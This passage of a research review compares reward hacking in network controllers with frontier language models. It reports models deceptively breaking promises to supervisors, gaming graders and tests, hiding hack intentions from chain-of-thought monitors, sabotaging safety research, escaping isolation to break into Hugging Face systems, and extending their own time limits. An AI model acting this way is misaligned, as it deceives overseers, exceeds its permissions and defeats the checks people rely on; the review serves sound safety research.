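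Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The measure mostly identified the authority that each version was trained to please. It partly failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

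They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favored the grader as training went on, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The same happened with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but could then finish the work only by using it. Documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, while documents for the other copy reversed these preferences.

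| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9 percent. The model kept its promise mainly when it believed that the grader would reward honesty. In one selected transcript, it recalled what both the grader and the leaders wanted, described its own plan as explicit deception, and carried it out. A second task, about falsifying reports, produced a similar pattern.

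These results come from a single training run of an old model, mostly on short tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that released models receive. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. But every checkpoint was trained on the same documents, so flaws in them can't easily explain why the difference grew.

Anthropic found milder effects in a version of Claude Mythos 5. As training went on, the model's internal activity in some coding environments showed more signs that it was aware of a grader, though its text almost never mentioned one. When researchers suppressed those signals, the model earned less reward from graders that judged its conduct, but the main changes were in presentation. It less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, remarked on its own good conduct or announced that it had followed instructions. The content of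 its solutions seemed to change little.

If a model tracks what its grader rewards, repairing the training environment helps less than it does in networking. When Yan and colleagues replaced emulator data with data from real viewers, Fugu learned to make better forecasts, and nothing in its training favored worse forecasts elsewhere. A stricter grader can stop a model from exploiting its tasks, as the hardened environments in the Reward Hacking Benchmark did, but the model may have learned only what that grader checks. Adding more training cases doesn't necessarily stop the model from tracking the grader, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns as much reward as one that shares the designer's aims.

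### Penalising the reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on models that planned their hacks openly in their written reasoning, or chain of thought, during training. In excerpts that Rogero reproduces, one model proposed making a checking function always return true, and another ended its plan with "Let's hack." According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, monitoring the reasoning caught far more hacks than monitoring actions alone.

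Baker and colleagues also made the monitor part of the reward, so that models lost points for reasoning about a hack. Models then learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning while still hacking.

To see why, suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and reasoning openly about a hack loses 1. On a task that the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0, a hack with open reasoning also earns 0, and a hack without it earns 1. Training then reinforces hacking without open reasoning, even if the model never plans to deceive anyone.

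The same uncertainty affects good results. OpenAI studied metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. In a test that tempted models to falsify logs, a late checkpoint of o3 showed such reasoning in 54.9 percent of samples and misbehaved in 95.2 percent. After its remaining training, the released model showed such reasoning in 2.7 percent and misbehaved in 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not tell whether the released model behaved well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing about the grader.

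Network controllers don't pose this problem. ReGuard's developers could search again after each repair and expect any remaining weakness to show up in the controller's choices, without having to consider whether the repair had taught the controller to hide something.

### Noticing the test

Models often recognise tests. OpenAI reports that on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during the part of its training that focused on capabilities. The share stayed at zero on ordinary capability tests. The training had not included alignment tests, so o3 was not simply repeating something it had learned from them. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming either, because metagaming also increased in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

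Recognising a test can lead to more cheating as well as better behaviour. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering hard research questions, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. A model that recognises a test may also choose the answer that looks good. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's and the users' preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between them as a test in one selected transcript and wrote code in the users' style. This is partly why they put the beliefs about these preferences into the weights instead.

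To find out whether awareness of a test changes Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic weakened internal signals associated with being tested and kept the scenarios the same. The 200 scenarios were selected to include many in which the model tended to mention a test. Weakening one of three signals reduced these mentions and modestly increased misbehaviour, such as accepting an authorisation the model could not verify. The other two signals had smaller or less consistent effects. Weakening unrelated signals, such as one derived from sentences about trains, changed misbehaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so some of the increase may be a side effect of weakening any signal.

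Anthropic's measures of test awareness also agreed only weakly with each other, but they all showed more awareness in stranger scenarios. Awareness was lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions and higher in suspicious ones, such as a request to buy nuclear material.

This matters most for adversarial environment search, which tends to move towards strange conditions. ReGuard gave Pensieve a connection of 0.001 megabits per second, and Pensieve processed that number like any other. A frontier model may take an equally odd task as a sign that somebody is testing it, and behave better than usual. The search could then miss a weakness that appears only in believable situations. Starting the search from records of real work would reduce this risk, though some dangerous situations would look suspicious even if they really happened.

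Field trials have less of this problem because people use the system for real tasks, so the model gets the same inputs as in normal use. OpenAI found and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample, both far below the rates in alignment tests. But these figures include only metagaming that appeared in the model's written reasoning, and a field trial can't safely cover the most dangerous requests.

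### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught models about several reward hacks, trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked, and tested them on unrelated tasks. Rogero reports that learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors, and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

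In the most successful remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but it is following instructions, so training does not strengthen a habit of breaking them. The remedy depends on the model's ability to represent permission, so awareness also gives developers a tool, though one that would not work on Pensieve.

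Nobody fully understands why inoculation works, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one defence among several. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts. Khursheed and colleagues also cite work in which models read documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, but still misbehaved more widely once they learned to hack. Permission that a model has read about earlier may therefore not replace permission in the training prompt.

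The spread does not always happen. When OpenAI ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues on o3's checkpoints, it found no misbehaviour on those tests, even though the checkpoints often reasoned about graders and misbehaved in other tests. The checkpoints had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during training. This fits the idea that successful cheating causes the spread and that thinking about graders alone does not, but the two companies' models and training differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

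When cheating on one task does spread to other behaviour, testing and repairing a system one task at a time becomes less reliable. A rule that stops Pensieve from requesting large chunks at the wrong moment fixes that failure, and Pensieve does no other work that the failure could have affected. But if a language model has learned to cheat on coding tasks, closing the loophole may not undo the effects on its other behaviour. A field trial on casual conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

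### The attacks of July 2026

A real incident seems to have involved several of these abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

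OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test (Fortune, 2026), and the models were apparently seeking the test answers that Hugging Face stored. But METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that the answers were only part of the explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the grader to accept it. They therefore worked on getting past the grader at least as much as on getting the answers.

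The models had written in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, according to Khursheed and colleagues. This suggests that the models represented a limit set by the designers and crossed it anyway. The incident shows how far an agent can go beyond its training environment. It can't show how often models would cross such limits in ordinary use, because it was a single case and mainly involved an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards.

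### Plans and habits

Much of this evidence relies on what models write, and written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives behaviour. OpenAI could not tell from the reasoning of o3's checkpoints why they misbehaved. Rogero notes that in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, 72 percent of the episodes with hacks included an explicit rationale. The rest had none. Even when a model does write a rationale, it may be justifying something it would have done anyway.

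But the reasoning is still of some use. METR (2025) gave models clues and tested whether their reasoning revealed that they had used them. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always revealed that use. Complicated schemes may therefore be easier to detect than simple ones, at least while models still need to work them out in writing.

A simple hack may not involve a plan. If skipping a difficult test happens to earn a reward, training makes skipping more likely, whether or not the model represents a grader. ChatGPT's goblins spread this way, and nobody suggests that the model planned to please a grader. The lessons from networking apply well to such habits because a developer can find the exploit, remove the opportunity and train again, as Decima's designers did when they made the end of each episode unpredictable.

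Højmark and colleagues tested whether training a model in specific hacks affects its behaviour beyond those hacks. Redwood Research had trained two open models in environments where they learned to pass by modifying the test files, an exploit the invented documents did not mention. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. A narrow habit of editing tests does not easily explain the gpt-oss-120b result, but it is a more plausible explanation for the Kimi result. However, Kimi may have shifted less because the documents were about OpenAI and Kimi is made by Moonshot.

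Results differ across the studies that Rogero compares on whether more capable models cheat more, as one might expect if awareness were the main cause of cheating. The software company Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, showed the same trend, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

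Differences in tasks and in companies' training could explain much of this disagreement, but results vary even for a single model. Gui saw almost no suspicious searching by Claude Opus 4.8. On another coding benchmark, Cursor used a second model to review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts and judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of its successes.

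## Whether findings about small controllers carry over to large models

Nobody seems to have taken a remedy that worked on a network controller and tested it in a matching experiment on a frontier model. The case for carrying the findings over is therefore an argument from analogy, with four premises:

1. Training optimises both kinds of system against a score that omits part of what their designers want.
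2. The controllers' failures come from that omission.
3. Frontier models fail for the same reason.
4. The differences between the two kinds of system do not defeat the remedies.

Researchers have published theory and evidence on incomplete scores and how far language models repeat the failures of older systems. The link between network controllers and frontier models is an inference, and so is most of the reasoning about whether the same remedies would work for both despite their differences.

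### Incomplete scores

Wang and Huang take the first premise as an axiom of their economic model. Suppose the designer gives aspect i of quality a weight wᵢ, and the reward gives it a weight rᵢ if the evaluation measures it. The agent then divides its effort as if the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured aspects

(1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured aspects

Here λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives, and the rest follows the designer's own priorities.

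For example, a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and writing readable code, which it does not. The designer values both equally, the reward gives the tests the same weight as the designer does, and each kind of quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 and 50. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on the tests and 20 on readability, and total quality falls by 5 percent. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

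Wang and Huang wrote the model for AI agents and report no experiments. Applying it to Aurora is an inference, but the model fits fairly well. The limited resource is the link's capacity, the measured aspect is the sender's own throughput, and the unmeasured aspect is everyone else's throughput. Aurora learned only from its reward, so its λ is effectively 1 and other people's traffic has no weight. A frontier model learns a great deal about what people want before reinforcement learning begins, and if it acts on some of that knowledge, its λ is lower.

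Wang and Huang's model applies too broadly to show that controllers are an especially good guide to chatbots. They adapted it from work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on how employees neglect duties that are hard to measure, and the same result covers controllers, chatbots and sales staff. The result has few exceptions, such as formal proofs that a program can check completely. Evidence that controllers can teach us about chatbots has to come from how the systems actually fail.

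### Whether omissions caused the controllers' failures

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the controllers failed because their reward left something out. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* reports that the gaps ReGuard found are shortfalls in reward. Sage's reward weights delivery rate at 0.60, delay at 0.25 and packet loss at 0.15. When Sage delivered 94 percent less data than BBR, it lost most of the largest term. The reward already covered what went wrong, but training had failed to produce a good policy for that link.

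In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) used formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a stated requirement, to check versions of Aurora, Pensieve and a job scheduler called DeepRM. They found that these systems did not always meet basic requirements. They suggest that a violation can be a sign of too little training or too little data, neither of which is a fault in the reward.

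Omissions from the reward explain some of the controllers' failures, mainly Aurora's unfair sharing and perhaps part of Pensieve's poor picture quality. This premise is easier to defend than a broader one that also counts conditions missing from the simulator, such as the rare extremes of the Internet, as omissions from the reward. The broader premise merges reward hacking with distribution shift, which needs a different repair. Only the failures caused by reward omissions can support an analogy about causes. More of the cases provide evidence about how to find failures, since field trials and searches exposed failures of every kind.

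### Old failures in newer systems

Dharna and colleagues make the fullest case that language models continue an older pattern. They argue that foundation models, the large pre-trained models behind today's chatbots and agents, have not removed the old failures and can "supercharge" them. Their 26 cases represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 are first-hand accounts that had not been published before.

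Two of the cases come from NetHack, a computer game in which the player descends through a dungeon, finds an amulet and returns to the surface. In a 2021 competition, many agents trained on the game's score stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters for points. Later, researchers built an additional reward from a language model's judgement of what looks like progress, and had an agent look for a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. When a monster eventually looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. This gave the agent a success rate of 40 percent, far higher than expected.

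Earlier algorithms had attempted the same task without finding this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more effectively and reach rarer parts of the game. This supports the claim that better systems find more loopholes, but it is one case, and Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising. Their collection therefore shows that a failure can recur in newer systems, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

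### Gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more direct test. They took the small environments that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 for simple reinforcement learning agents and presented them to language models as text. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but not the goal or the safety rules. Four models played up to 50 steps per episode with no training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward.

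In the boat race, the agent is meant to sail around a course, but it can earn about as much reward by moving back and forth over one arrow.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

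GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as reward hacking. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking did better on both measures, so GPT-5-mini's behaviour looks more like an ordinary poor policy. The trained models are a clearer case. Compared with the Instruct model that knew the goal, they earned about three times the reward but made almost no progress round the course. If the episodes were equally long, this is reward hacking by the test used earlier.

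Before training, the small models scored near the minimum in all four training environments and showed no comparable gap between reward and performance, so reinforcement learning produced the gap. In another environment, where the reward matched the intended objective, the same kind of training steadily improved performance at every model size. The environments also differ in other ways, but this contrast is the best evidence that an incomplete reward causes the same failure in language models as in older agents.

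In a second environment, a supervisor punishes the model for taking a shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present. The untrained models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they may not have understood the rule. After training, the largest model earned a visible reward of about 40, close to the maximum, while its hidden performance was about 25. This high reward suggests it had learned to avoid the shortcut under supervision and use it otherwise. Those runs ended before training had finished because funds were limited.

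Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard remedies, and none closed the gap:

- crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes
- prompts that encouraged exploration
- a longer memory of past moves
- a bonus for varied outputs, which had no effect when small and made the model incoherent when large

They blame the failure on exploration, since the models settled on a rewarding habit before discovering the intended behaviour. That explanation seems incomplete, because sailing round the course earns hardly more than shuttling, so even a model that discovered it would have little reason to prefer it. All four remedies help a system find reward or learn from it, but none changes what is rewarded. The experiments don't show whether correcting the reward, as the fairness cases in networking suggest, would have worked.

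A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In an environment that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

The study weakens the objection that language models fail for entirely different reasons, but it doesn't show that omitted goals explain most failures of frontier models. Those models are far larger and work with tools, and Çağatan and Zhao leave it to later work to test whether their findings apply to such agents. Frontier models that have learned to cheat from a flawed reward can also fail in other ways, such as by sabotaging unrelated work.

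### Capability and sudden changes

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an older study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, examined how such failures change with an agent's capability. They designed nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling road traffic, setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They increased the number of weights in the agents by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and compared the proxy with the true reward.

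As the networks grew, five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. True reward also fell when the researchers let the traffic controller choose its acceleration more precisely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. With the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward. Three of those four gave too little weight to something the designers wanted, such as gentle acceleration, so an imperfect reward does not always do more harm as networks grow.

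These results partly support the analogy because they show the same proxy becoming harmful as networks grow, without any change in the type of system. But if behaviour can change abruptly with size, good behaviour in a small system is poor evidence about a large one. Findings about small controllers are therefore more reliable as evidence of a problem in large models than as evidence that there is none.

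### Open and fixed actions

Engineers can often repair a controller by removing one of its possible actions. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put dangerous strain on the machine. The team removed those coils from the controller's possible actions and retrained it successfully. This kind of repair is harder for an agent that writes and runs code, because its possible actions don't form a short list. When one automated research system's experiments ran past a two-hour limit, it edited its own code to extend the limit to four hours.

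Wang and Huang analyse this difference by counting tools. They assume that each of T tools adds at least one aspect of quality, and that a fraction α of the pairs adds another, because the agent can also combine tools badly:

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

With α at 0.2, six tools give at least 9 aspects and sixty give at least 414. An evaluation with one check per tool therefore covers at most two thirds of the aspects with six tools and about 14 percent with sixty. Coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless evaluation effort grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

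Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but this does not follow from their model. For the same coding agent, with λ at 0.5 and many equally important aspects, the loss of quality is 3.8 percent when the evaluation covers two thirds of the aspects and 4.4 percent when it covers 14 percent. At 1 percent coverage the loss is only 0.5 percent, because an evaluation that measures so little diverts little effort. The loss becomes severe if the reward gives the few measured aspects much more weight. At 14 percent coverage, making each check count ten times as much raises the loss to 43 percent. That may be realistic for an agent whose whole reward depends on a few tests.

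They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. If so, adding measurements would help less than it does in networking, where Pensieve's choice of bitrate cannot make a measurement of picture quality less accurate.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an older Interconnects essay on reinforcement learning, argues that differences between a simulator and the physical world prevent some exploits from working on a real robot, but in digital work the training and real environments can be identical. A streaming controller that exploited an error in replay would lose its advantage on a real connection. But a coding agent that learns to weaken tests can also weaken them in a customer's project, so making the training environment more realistic does not remove the exploit.

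### Many tasks and prior knowledge

A controller does only one task, which limits both the harm it can do and the testing it needs. In a general model, a reward for one quality can affect everything the model does. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered every story that people tested towards a wedding party, sometimes by starting a new story. A field trial or search can still detect such behavior, but only if it covers enough kinds of tasks, and each kind may need its own measure of success.

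Prior knowledge can make a model more or less likely to hack its reward. In one Minecraft experiment, a glitch made an item appear in the player's inventory without the player having crafted it, and the reward counted it. A model pre-trained on a broad collection of human play learned to use the glitch and failed to progress to better tools. A version with additional training on the first minutes of play avoided this problem, and the researchers thought this was because it had learned the proper method well enough. This suggests teaching a model the intended method thoroughly before reinforcement learning begins. That remedy has no equivalent for Pensieve or Aurora, which started with no knowledge of their tasks.

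Strategic awareness is probably the most serious difference, but simpler systems can also behave differently under test. In a 2001 experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tested every mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Unlike a frontier model, they relied on a fixed set of inputs, which a researcher could change.

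### Searches that exploit their own score

Automated search has another weakness, because the search program is also optimising a score. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, which trains a program to design environments where one agent does well and another badly, and uses the difference to estimate regret. In a robotics version, the program seemed to tell the two agents apart, and pushed one harder while making the task easier for the other. The measured regret grew without revealing a real weakness. ReGuard avoids this problem because the controller and the reference rules face identical network conditions. Developers can take the same precaution by giving two language models the same tasks.

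Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, is a harder case. Another model scored the answers, and the search filled its collection with prompts whose safe answers the scorer marked as unsafe. Rainbow Teaming then switched to a judge that compares answers, which was harder to fool. A network search that measures throughput needs no judge, so this part of the method carries over to language models only where success is easy to measure.

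Comparing a system's actions with those of a trusted one does not reliably detect reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested three simple detectors that flagged policies for acting too differently from a smaller network whose behaviour was acceptable. On at least one task, each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

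### Proving that a controller is safe

Researchers can prove some things about small controllers. Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, takes a neural network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q that describes a forbidden output. It then looks for an input x for which

P(x) and Q(N(x))

are both true. Any such input is a counterexample. If the tool shows that none exists, the requirement holds for every input that P allows, even if there are infinitely many.

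Some requirements involve several decisions in a row. For example, a congestion controller should not keep its sending rate low for long on an excellent link. To check k decisions, whiRL joins k copies of the network and requires each copy's inputs to follow from the previous ones. In the worst case, this increases the work from about 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ steps, where n is the number of neurons in the network. Aurora has 48 neurons and Pensieve has 384, while the verification methods of 2021 could handle tens of thousands at most.

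Verification works on these controllers partly because they are small and partly because experts chose their inputs by hand, so an engineer can express "no packet loss and low delay" as limits on a few numbers. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a second version of whiRL, which added more powerful proof techniques and ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

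The ReGuard paper nevertheless calls formal verification impractical for closed-loop controllers such as Sage, whose decisions affect the network conditions they measure next. Verification would require modeling the policy, the queue, the losses and the delays, and how they affect one another. Sage also has 69 inputs, more than twice as many as Aurora. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two tools have different purposes. whiRL can use a loose model of the network that allows some impossible sequences of measurements. If no violation exists in that model, the proof is valid for runs of the length checked, but a violation that whiRL does find may be impossible in practice. ReGuard estimates how much performance a controller gives up, and that estimate would be meaningless if it were based on an impossible network.

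Like a reward, a proof can be incomplete, because it covers only the requirement someone wrote down. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a later verification tool, reports that the whiRL researchers encoded a requirement for Aurora incorrectly in their papers. The researchers confirmed the mistake.

Frontier models are far too large for these methods, but stating the requirement is probably the greater obstacle. Nobody knows how to express "this report would mislead the user" as limits on a model's inputs and outputs. Searches like ReGuard's transfer better because they only need to run the system and score the result. Developers can also look for evidence of a hack in a frontier model's written reasoning and internal activity, though finding none doesn't prove that there isn't one.
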